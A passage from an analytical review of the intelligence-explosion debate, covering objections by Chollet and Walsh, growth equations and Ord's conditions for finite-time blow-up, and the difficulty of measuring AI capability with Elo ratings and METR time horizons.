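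The discussion under the forum post raises a problem for both weak and strong versions of the argument. The post predicts that research effort will grow roughly in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Hiring more people means drawing on an ever weaker pool of candidates, whereas every copy of Ava, a talented engineer, would be as good as she is and could retrain in a new speciality. A commenter replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science depends on disagreement between different minds, but conceded that a few copies would help almost proportionally. The dispute is therefore about very large numbers of copies, for which the example of one engineer gives little guidance.

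### Chollet: intelligence needs a world

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, rejects the idea of a mind that improves itself in isolation. Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay and answers it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published the same year by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

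Chollet's main claim is that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, a culture and a particular set of problems. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive beyond a few days. Children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence. Most of what people can do depends on books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would achieve little. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes a related distinction between intelligence, meaning what a single mind can do, and "techne", a broader problem-solving ability that can include the use of tools.

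Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this use of a trivial result. Yudkowsky explains that the argument fails because the actual world has patterns. Across all possible sequences of coin tosses, a thousand heads in a row are no evidence about the next toss, but in the actual world they are strong evidence. A method that learns patterns can therefore be more general than another in every way that matters in practice.

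This rebuttal does not defeat the point about culture. Yudkowsky answers that point with AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human players of Go after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. He says an AI system may need experience, but not necessarily decades of it. But Go is a favourable case because its rules determine who has won, so the program's improvement can always be measured. Much research has no such measure, and experiments take time.

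Chollet also argues that science already improves itself without exploding. Scientists use earlier discoveries to make new ones, yet he thinks physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. He sees the same loop in robots that build better robots and in investors who reinvest their gains, and expects bottlenecks and opposing forces to restrain all of them. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees that individual intelligence is overrated but says that science has been accelerating because its discoveries lead to better research tools. For example, quantum physics led to better computers, which help physicists by running simulations.

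Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear and blames human institutions. He argues that Chollet goes too far in saying that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, since the world economy has done so. He also points out that every new scientist has to learn from scratch, while what one program has learned can be copied to another. He guesses that AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster, with the same computers, might make progress fifty times faster.

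Chollet has shown that a feedback loop is not enough for an intelligence explosion. But human science is an imperfect guide to how strong the loop would be in AI, because a discovery in physics does not quickly produce more physicists, whereas a more efficient AI system could run more copies of itself at the same time.

### Walsh and the limits of computation

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) argues that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable. His first argument is that faster chips do not by themselves produce more intelligence, just as a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. The distinction matters less for machines that can already do research. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second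 what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would be far more capable than any human institution, even if it were no cleverer than those scientists.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises Walsh's other arguments. He thinks humans are vain to assume that self-improvement takes off around the human level. He also thinks intelligence may have an upper bound, perhaps a physical one. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but would be surprised if evolution had happened to stop close to them.

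Walsh argues from computational complexity that exponentially better hardware might yield only linear progress in AI. For some problems, the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a size of only about n + 10 in the same time. Making AI more intelligent may be a problem of this kind.

The objection's "if" clause is its weak point, because complexity results usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, while engineers can often make do with good answers to typical ones. Gwern discusses a version by the writer Ramez Naam, who used protein folding as his example. The AI system AlphaFold 2 can now predict the structures of many proteins accurately, without solving every conceivable case. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that a superintelligent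 machine need not solve problems that no computer can solve, because solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. He adds, more speculatively, that new kinds of computer might avoid some of the limits.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord raised a different objection, based on the theory of computation. He argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a fundamentally more powerful class. Chalmers replied that superintelligence does not require a machine of a more powerful class. If human brains are equivalent to ordinary computers, then the minds of mice, apes, average people and Einstein all belong to the same class, and Bringsjord's argument does not show that Einstein is near the upper limit of intelligence within it.

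## Equations of self-improvement and when they reach infinity

Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Bostrom's formula both depend on how strongly a system's capability feeds back into the speed of its own improvement. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the system's capability, on whatever scale the modeller has chosen, and p is the strength of that feedback. When A doubles, the speed of improvement rises by about 41 per cent if p = 0.5, doubles if p = 1 and quadruples if p = 2.

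The table follows four systems that start at A = 1, with k = 0.5 a year.

| p | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | A after 2 years | A after 10 years | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 2.25 | 12.25 | never |
| 1 | the same | 2.72 | 148 | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 2.87 | 1,024 | year 20 |
| 2 | half as long | infinite | no value | year 2 |

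After two years the system with p = 1.1 is less than 6 per cent ahead of the exponential. After ten years it is seven times as large as the exponential. It reaches infinity at year 20 because each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the one before.

For any p above 1, a system that starts at 1 reaches infinity after 1/(k(p - 1)) years. When p is close to 1, a small error in p can change this date greatly. If k is 0.5 and a researcher measures p as 1.1, give or take 0.1, the system could reach infinity in ten years (p = 1.2) or never (p = 1).

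### A test for any growth law

Real feedback need not follow a power of A. Ord considers any rule of the form dA/dt = f(A) and asks when it leads to infinity. The method is to add up time. A system at level A improves at speed f(A), so a tiny gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by the speed of the car. The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ all the way up is the sum of these pieces:

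T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity at time T if and only if the integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He adds that f(A) must stay above zero, because growth stops at any level where f(A) is zero. For the power law with p = 1.1, the integral is 20, which matches the table.

The test shows why a double exponential never reaches infinity. In the simplest case, f(A) = A ln A, so the percentage growth rate, ln A, keeps rising. If A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, the first doubling takes ln(2/1) = 0.69 years, the second ln(3/2) = 0.41, the third ln(4/3) = 0.29 and the hundredth about 0.01. Each doubling is quicker than the last, but n of them take ln(n + 1) years altogether, which grows without limit as n increases. A thousand doublings take 6.9 years and a million take 13.8.

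Multiplying by one more logarithm, as in A ln A ln(ln A), gives a triple exponential, which also stays finite. Squaring the logarithm instead, as in A(ln A)², makes A reach infinity in finite time. So in this continuous setting, only a very narrow range of growth laws is faster than exponential without doing so. Economists already regard p = 1 as a knife edge, since an exponent has little reason to be exactly 1, and A ln A looks like an even more special case.

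Ord replies that the strip looks so thin only to someone who has already assumed a power law. A ln A would arise naturally, he says, if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grew in proportion to ln A because they learn a little from one another's work. He admits that duplicated effort or a shortage of easy discoveries could push such a system out of the strip.

### The early modellers

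Ray Solomonoff, who studied how machines can learn general rules from data, proposed an equation of this kind long before the recent economic models. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumes that human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years. If an equal number of artificial scientists joined them, the cost would halve every two years.

He wrote c for the size of the whole research community, counting the human one as 1, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending at a rate R adds artificial researchers at the rate dc/dt = Rx. The community in turn improves computing at the rate d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c, where the constant is set so that x doubles every four years when c = 1. Combining the two equations gives dc/dt = 0.087(c² - 1) + R. Once c is large, the c² term is much larger than the others, and the growth is hyperbolic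 with p = 2.

Solomonoff calculates that research capacity reaches infinity after 4.62 years if a year's spending at the initial price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has (R = 1). With a tenth of the money it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore multiplies the time by less than five, because most of the growth comes from the feedback rather than the money.

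Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He took ten thousand such machines to match the computer science community, which would put their cost at $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. If $10 million a year were spent from that point, his equations would reach infinity in about 11 years. He did not believe in the infinity, and wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, but he thought research capacity was very likely to grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. His worry was the assumption that the cost of computing would fall endlessly, since for undiscovered technologies he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

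The roboticist Hans Moravec reached similar results in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He first supposed that each extra unit of knowledge, W, multiplies computing speed, V, by the same factor, so V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computing speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, but if computers do the research at a pace proportional to their speed, V reaches infinity in a finite time.

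Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, so he tried weaker assumptions. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge (V = W), growth is exponential. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, then V = W². He had expected this mild assumption to avoid infinity, but when people also contribute knowledge at a steady rate, the solution is W = tan t, which becomes infinite when t is about 1.57. Just after that, the formula makes knowledge jump to minus infinity, which makes no sense as history.

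At the time, he could not solve the cases between V = W and V = W². Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any exponent above 1 gives an infinity, which comes later and later as the exponent approaches 1. He also found the thin strip separating growth that stays finite from growth that reaches infinity. Starting from x = 1, the rule dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) gives a double exponential, which is 4.3 at t = 0.9. Squaring the bracketed term gives about 8,100 at t = 0.9 and infinity at t = 1.

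In an online discussion of the 1999 equations that November, Hal Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating more computers and people would waste some of their effort. Whether this prevents the infinity depends on the equation and on how sharply returns diminish. Suppose research speed rises only as V^q, with q below 1. In the version with V = W², the exponent becomes 2q, so the infinity disappears once q falls to one half. In the version with V = e^W, any positive q still leads to infinity, only later. Another participant complained that these exercises were reinventing fifty years of economic research on growth.

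Although Ray Kurzweil is associated with the singularity, he did not expect a mathematical one. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec that Ord describes, he argued for dA/dt = kA ln A because it avoids the infinity, and he thought its doubly exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data. He found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". This is a fair objection to taking an infinity literally, but it doesn't support his own equation, because a finite world can't sustain endless doubly exponential growth either.

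Nick Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance, which Thorstad criticised, fits the same scheme. Suppose that optimization power grows as I^a and recalcitrance as I^b, where I is intelligence. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to I^(a - b), so p = a - b. If a system does all its own design work, and twice the intelligence means twice the design work, then a = 1 and the outcome depends on the sign of b. If improvements become slightly easier as intelligence rises, b is negative and the equation reaches infinity. If they stay equally hard, growth is exponential, and if they become harder, growth is slower. Bostrom's suggestion amounts to b = -1, and Thorstad's evidence about the rising cost of better chips amounts to b above zero. A defender could still reject Thorstad's conclusion by arguing that twice the intelligence does much more than twice the design work, which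 would make a larger than 1.

### Loops that go round in steps

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as though each tiny gain in capability immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a model before that model can help develop its successor. The main result in Ord's August 2026 paper concerns the effect of these delays.

The critics of Good's argument pointed out that the size of the steps matters. If the first round of a loop adds 10 points of capability and each later round adds 0.8 times as much as the last, the loop will never add more than 50 points in total. After ten rounds it has gained 44.6. A second loop adds 10 points, then 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on. After ten rounds it has gained only 29.3, but its total has no limit and passes 50 in round 83.

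Whether capability reaches infinity also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose A_n is capability after n rounds, and the next round adds f(A_n). If every round takes the same time, capability is finite at any given date, however fast f grows, because the system has completed only finitely many rounds and each added a finite amount. With f(A) = A² and a start at 1, capability grows doubly exponentially: 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with the same start, reaches infinity at time 1.

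Ord therefore builds a model in which the rounds can change in length. He calls the time that round n takes the generation time, T_n, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If each round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, like the doublings of a hyperbolic curve with p = 2. If round n takes 1/n years, the rounds still shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite.

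His theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, because it allows infinitely many steps in a finite time.
- The gains in capability add up to an infinite total. This is the boundlessness condition.

The proof is short. If the generation times have no finite total, the system completes only finitely many rounds by any given date, so its total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a fixed level however many rounds are completed. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish before a finite date, and A grows past every finite level by then.

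Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other, as Ord shows with two extreme loops. In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A, but the loop never reaches infinity. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A, yet the loop does reach infinity.

Starting from 1, the loop that stays finite grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then about 10^620, all within 2.1 units of time. The loop that reaches infinity takes about 100.6 units to do so, and one unit before then it has gained only about 461. Anyone worried about the consequences therefore has more reason to fear the loop that stays finite. The theorem correctly sorts growth by whether it reaches infinity, but that is a poor guide to how alarming the growth would be to live through.

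The older models can pass Ord's test if their rounds of improvement shrink quickly enough. He retells Solomonoff's idea with rounder numbers, in which the first doubling of computing speed takes 2 years, the next 1 year and the next half a year, so that speed reaches infinity after 4 years. Moravec had also worked with generation times, and found that the nth generation of machines need not be exponentially faster than the first. The total time stays finite if it is n² times faster, but not if it is only n times faster.

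Ord doubts that anyone could make generation times shrink towards zero. A self-improvement loop that requires a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process takes decades. One that works through better pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but such fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. Each kind of loop probably has a minimum duration, and any minimum prevents growth from reaching infinity in finite time. He concludes that super-exponential growth without an infinity, which looked like a curiosity in the continuous equations, is the default.

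This is also why he tells researchers to track generation time separately from doubling time. A loop that doubles capability in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two. If each generation achieves more than the last but takes just as long, the doubling time falls towards zero, yet the system never reaches infinity.

The conclusion about minimum durations is sound, but growth can still be extremely fast. If the system with p = 2 from the table, which reaches infinity at year 2, improves in steps of one day instead, it no longer reaches infinity. But nine days after A reaches 730, it exceeds 10^100. A minimum generation time slows growth to a manageable rate only if something also limits how much each round can achieve.

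### Phases and ceilings

Ord includes such a limit in his sketch of how an intelligence explosion might run. He assumes that each round multiplies capability by about the same factor, and that the time each round takes falls for a while and then hits a floor. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When the rounds can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, capability nears an upper limit and levels off, so the machine-speed exponential is the early part of a logistic curve.

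A numerical example shows how a minimum round length ends the acceleration. Suppose each round of self-improvement raises capability by half, the first round takes a year, and each later round is 10 per cent shorter than the one before. With no minimum, infinitely many rounds would be complete in ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the rounds reach that limit after about nine years and two months, when capability is some 17,000 times its starting level. Growth is then exponential, at about 130-fold a year, and at the ten-year mark capability is roughly 650,000 times its starting level. A hyperbolic model fitted to the early years would have correctly predicted an extraordinary increase, though not an infinite one as it implied.

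A ceiling on capability has a similar effect. Adding a ceiling of 1,000 to the p = 2 system gives dA/dt = 0.5A²(1 - A/1000). Capability still reaches 10 at year 1.80, as it does without the ceiling. Instead of becoming infinite at year 2, it reaches half the ceiling about four days after that date and 99 per cent of it four days later. The date of infinity is therefore a good estimate of when the steep climb happens if the ceiling is high, but with a ceiling of 3 there is hardly any climb to predict.

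Ord lists several possible limits on self-improvement. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and would fail to predict some chaotic systems. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another kind of program could do on the same chip. Training data may lack information about some subjects, especially knowledge that people don't put into words. An AI system may also start out too limited to improve much. An intelligence explosion could stop at any of these limits, although discussions often assume that it would stop only at perfect rationality. Two explosions with different starting points could also end at different levels of ability.

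Other limits would restrict the speed of improvement instead of its final level. A cap on the amount of improvement per year turns the curve into a straight line, and a cap on the percentage growth rate turns it into an exponential.

The firmest physical limits are very far away. Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of a given size and energy can contain. For one kilogram of matter within one metre, the bound is about 10^43 bits. Even the double exponential from the table of growth curves, which starts at 10 per cent a year, takes 46 years to grow by a factor of 10^43. Expansion into space relaxes the limits on resources only slowly, because nothing travels faster than light and so the volume within reach grows at most as the cube of time. Any exponential eventually outgrows that volume.

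Sandberg notes that growth in knowledge or culture may not depend so closely on resources, although the universe might contain only a finite number of useful facts, each harder to find than the last. In that case, knowledge would follow a logistic curve.

Some economists have excluded infinity from the start. In one paper that Sandberg discusses, a plausible history of knowledge must satisfy two rules. Knowledge must never become infinite in finite time, and it must never have been zero at any past date. The power law breaks the first rule when p is above 1 and the second when p is below 1. For example, the system with p = 0.5 in the table would have had zero capability four years before the start. Only p = 1 satisfies both rules, so the paper concludes that growth must be exponential. Sandberg objects that an equation this abstract need not hold for all time. His objection seems decisive,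 because the rules exclude equations for their behaviour at dates to which nobody proposes to apply them.

### What measurements can settle

If capability I grows at a rate of at least aI^p, with p above 1, *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* gives the latest time at which it can reach infinity as I₀^(1 - p)/(a(p - 1)), where I₀ is the starting level. The same formula gives the table's dates, but here it is an upper bound. The framework also covers systems in which the strong feedback begins only above some threshold, but its formula for a system that starts below the threshold wrongly gives a negative time. It omits the time the system takes to reach the threshold, if it ever does.

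The framework starts its treatment of physics with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a 100-megawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^28 bits a second. The framework also includes limits on how fast data can move in and out of machines and memory, and it uses the tightest of all these limits as the ceiling on processing.

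Yet a ceiling on processing does not rule out infinity, because power limits restrict how many operations a system can perform but not how much a more capable system gains from each one. In the framework's theorem, the speed of improvement is at most the processing ceiling multiplied by a second factor, how much a system at a given level gains from its processing. The theorem excludes infinity only if that second factor also fails the blow-up test. If the factor grows as I², capability still goes to infinity in the equation, even with a fixed supply of electricity.

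The framework also includes an empirical test. Researchers would estimate p by measuring how steeply the speed of improvement rises with capability, then test whether they can reject the hypothesis that p is 1 or less. If they can't, and the processing limits hold, the system counts as certified against a singularity. This gets the burden of proof backwards, because noisy data often fail to reject a false hypothesis. A laboratory with poor measurements would therefore find it easier to obtain the certificate than one with good measurements.

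Another problem is that the framework's recommended measure of capability rules out a singularity for any system. It scores a system by how far its errors on a set of benchmarks have fallen towards the lowest achievable level, so the score stops rising once the errors reach that level. A system whose errors are now twice the minimum on every task can gain only 0.69 more units.

Ord's warning applies to any such test. If the growth law might not be a power of A, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an eventual infinity. The blow-up condition depends on the whole range of A up to infinity, and strong growth in one part can offset weak growth in another. In his example, capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If that pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at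 every date, although someone used to the power law would mistake it for hyperbolic growth.

The opposite error is also possible. With f(A) = A^0.99 ln A, growth is slower than exponential in the long run, but the percentage growth rate keeps rising until A reaches about 3 × 10^43, so anyone measuring it before then would find acceleration. Ord still treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also want to know whether the exponent is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that policymakers might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

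These difficulties concern predicting infinity, and Ord does not think that danger depends on reaching it. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster but speeds it up no further, so there is no runaway loop. If people alone would have moved capability along a curve A(t), capability now follows A(10t), which has the same shape. An exponential remains an exponential, and its exponent p is still 1. But a doubling that used to take a year now takes about five weeks, and society has one year to adjust to what would have been a decade of progress.

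## Whether intelligence can be measured on one scale

Every equation of self-improvement contains a variable for capability, but Ord sees two obstacles to measuring it. Researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and even where they can rank AI systems from worst to best, they have no agreed way to measure the gaps between them. A ranking of three systems fits the scores 1, 2, 3 as well as 10, 100, 1,000, so the same ranking is consistent with both linear and exponential growth.

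### Performance or learning

AI researchers mostly measure a system's performance by the share of a set of tasks it completes. The most general version, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, averages performance over every task that a computer could in principle set, with more weight on simpler tasks. Nobody can compute this score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a theoretical guide, but describes superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. This comparison ranks superintelligence above those experts but does not measure how far above human level it is.

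In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, rather than how well it performs them. His definition takes account of what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent. A developer can therefore make a system more skilled by giving it more training data, and its benchmark scores could rise steeply while its intelligence, as Chollet defines it, stays the same.

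*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems already meet them, while Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzle tests may measure only a talent for one class of puzzle.

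For an intelligence explosion, performance at AI research matters most, because a system that does good research speeds up progress even if it learned inefficiently. Learning efficiency also matters if the research keeps involving problems unlike those in the training data.

### Chess on two scales

Chess has an accepted rating system, Elo, and a long record of computer play. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to win 64 per cent of the points in their games. In a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, the computer scientist Ed Felten showed that the ratings of chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. He found it very plausible that designing machines would show the same diminishing returns. If a machine's intelligence improves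 at a speed proportional to the logarithm of its current level, then after time T it has grown only about as T log T, barely faster than a straight line, and Good's intelligence explosion would not happen.

But an Elo rating is itself a logarithm of a player's strength. In the underlying model, two players are expected to share the game points in the ratio of their strengths. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to a split of 64 to 36, so every 100 Elo points multiply strength by 1.78. Felten put the progress of chess programs at about 50 Elo points a year. Over thirty years, that is a linear gain of 1,500 points, which is equivalent to strength growing exponentially by 33 per cent a year, or about 5,600-fold in total.

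Felten's readers raised this objection, and he replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that the two scales make identical predictions, and that anyone can turn a linear record into an exponential one by changing the scale. He defended Elo as the more natural measure because chess officials had adopted it long before the argument about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sets its player classes at equal intervals of 200 points. These are good reasons to use Elo to classify chess players, but they do not show that the speed of machine design would follow Elo rather than strength.

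Switching to strength does not by itself produce an explosion, however. Felten says computing power grew 60 per cent a year. If algorithms improved equally fast, the two together grew about 2.6-fold a year, while strength grew 1.33-fold. Strength therefore rose roughly as the 0.3 power of the inputs. If design speed depended on intelligence in the same way, the growth exponent p would be 0.3, far below the threshold for infinity. But the fourth power of strength ranks the programs in the same order and would make p about 1.2, which does lead to infinity. The chess record cannot show which scale is right for machine design, because the programs did not design their successors. Felten's argument casts doubt on Good's word "unquestionably", but it is not evidence that the returns to machine design are too low for an explosion.

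Felten also pointed out that chess ratings have a ceiling on either scale. A player who errs on one move in a hundred plays half of all fifty-move games without a mistake. That player would score at least a quarter of the points against a perfect opponent, and so would be at most about 200 Elo points behind. Felten cited an estimate of 3600 for perfect play, when the best programs were rated about 3400 to 3500.

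Hutter shows that another change of scale can turn even a bounded score into an unbounded one. If perfect play scores 1 and a program scores I, then 1/(1 - I) grows without limit as the program approaches perfection. He thinks the original scale is more plausible, since a program that scores 1 is only slightly better than one that scores 0.999.

### Which singularities survive a change of scale

Taking the logarithm of a measure cannot remove a singularity. If the measure passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too, though it climbs much more slowly. Ord concludes that researchers looking for a singularity need not choose between a measure and its logarithm. They do have to choose if they are looking for super-exponential growth, because the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, and the logarithm of that is a straight line.

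The growth exponent also changes with the scale. If A grows with p = 2, then A² grows with p = 1.5 and √A with p = 3, so two teams could measure the same progress, report different exponents and both be right. But an exponent above 1 stays above 1 under changes of scale like these.

Ord's result applies only to pairs of measures that go to infinity together. His counterexample is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. In the table, a system's accuracy on a kind of task rises by ten percentage points a year, and the time between failures is measured as the average number of tasks per failure.

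| Year | Accuracy | Tasks per failure | Natural logarithm of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 2.30 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 100 | 4.61 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite | infinite |

The number of tasks per failure follows the hyperbolic curve in the table of five growth curves. It becomes infinite in year 10 only because the system stops making mistakes on these tasks. Physicists call this kind of infinity, which comes from the choice of coordinates, a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, but physicists took decades to recognize it as one.

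The last few errors may also matter little in practice. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten gives every right answer one fixed value and every wrong answer a lower one. In this model, most of the benefit from AI arrives soon after it overtakes people, and further gains shrink towards zero. He admits that the model is too simple, since better answers to one task may help with others. The model is least convincing for long jobs in which every step must go right. A job with 1,000 steps almost never succeeds at 99 per cent accuracy per step, but it succeeds 37 per cent of the time at 99.9 per cent and 90 per cent at 99.99 per cent.

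### The time horizon as a measure

METR's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which an AI model's estimated success rate is 50 per cent. To estimate it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled about 170 tasks, timed skilled people on most of them and ran AI models on the same set. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve of success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon resembles a mean time between failures, but it is not how long a model can work alone. METR (2026) notes that AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do.

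The method comes from psychological testing, where a statistical model gives each person an ability score and each question a difficulty. Kwa and colleagues set a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time it takes humans, which makes an AI model's ability score the logarithm of its horizon. Exponential growth in the horizon is therefore a straight line in ability, just as exponential growth in chess strength is a straight line in Elo. Hours are easier to interpret than ability scores, but METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation.

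The numbers also depend on which tasks and people METR chooses. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the code's maintainers did.

The definition of a time horizon can greatly change the result. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. The success rates of both people and models fall as tasks get longer, and the new horizon is the length at which the two curves cross. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its curve fell at almost the same rate as the human one, so the two crossed only at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. Assuming that better-motivated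 people would succeed on half of 16-hour tasks, instead of 22 per cent, lowers the same model's new horizon to 35.9 minutes.

Even the ranking changed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was far behind Claude with the original human results, at 440 minutes, but slightly ahead with the stronger human results, at 39.4 minutes. The author warned against reading much into the enormous figure, which is very sensitive to small errors when the curves are nearly parallel. The formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, so the figure is close to a coordinate singularity.

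METR's own horizon could become infinite too. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI system able to do every task that human experts can, with at least a 50 per cent success rate, would by definition have an infinite 50 per cent horizon. The trend would then have to curve up to a vertical asymptote, but they add that the system would not be arbitrarily capable. Ord agrees. He says it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and other systems might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. His theorem requires rounds of self-improvement to get shorter for a singularity to occur, and he doubts that a horizon going to infinity would shorten them, because the horizon measures duration rather than speed.

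Whether an infinite horizon is possible depends on why AI systems fail at long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord assumed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of human-equivalent work. The 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and becomes infinite only if the risk falls to zero. This model predicts that the 80 per cent horizon will be about a third of the 50 per cent one, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing success rates across tasks cannot distinguish a risk that falls during each task from differences between the tasks.

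Another forum post, *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, argues that longer tasks are both harder and made up of more steps. A clever enough system could overcome the difficulty at every length, but a system that makes random errors it cannot correct will fail once tasks are long enough. METR's tasks combine both obstacles, so the trend in time horizons cannot show which one limits AI systems.

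### Speed and intelligence

Even an agreed test of performance would not show whether a system had become more intelligent or merely faster. Hutter imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If better computers speed up the minds and their world equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the computers' speed grows hyperbolically, the inhabitants live through an endless future in a finite amount of outside time.

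People outside see the society accelerate until they can no longer follow it. For a while they can record it and replay it in slow motion, but Hutter thinks it may eventually look like noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from randomness. By then the society's speed has exploded as measured by the outside clock, but neither the people outside nor those inside have seen intelligence explode.

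The result changes if the extra computing power speeds up only the minds and not their world. Each mind can then think longer about everything it observes, which should improve its decisions, although Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. If the power is used to create more minds instead, no individual becomes more intelligent, but the society may invent things faster.

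Hutter's outsiders are too passive to be a good model of people who use AI for research. Researchers could test a new drug or use a computer to check a proof without understanding how the AI found it, and they could count such results each year. Those counts would reveal an explosion of speed. To recognise an explosion of intelligence, researchers would also need to see AI systems solve problems that slower versions could not solve in any amount of time.

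Hutter and Legg devised a score for intelligence that runs from 0 to 1, so intelligence measured this way cannot become infinite. Hutter does not think this rules out an intelligence explosion. People may be so far below the maximum that a rise towards it would look like an explosion to them, and a tiny advantage near the maximum might decide which system prevails.

### Why modellers count computing power

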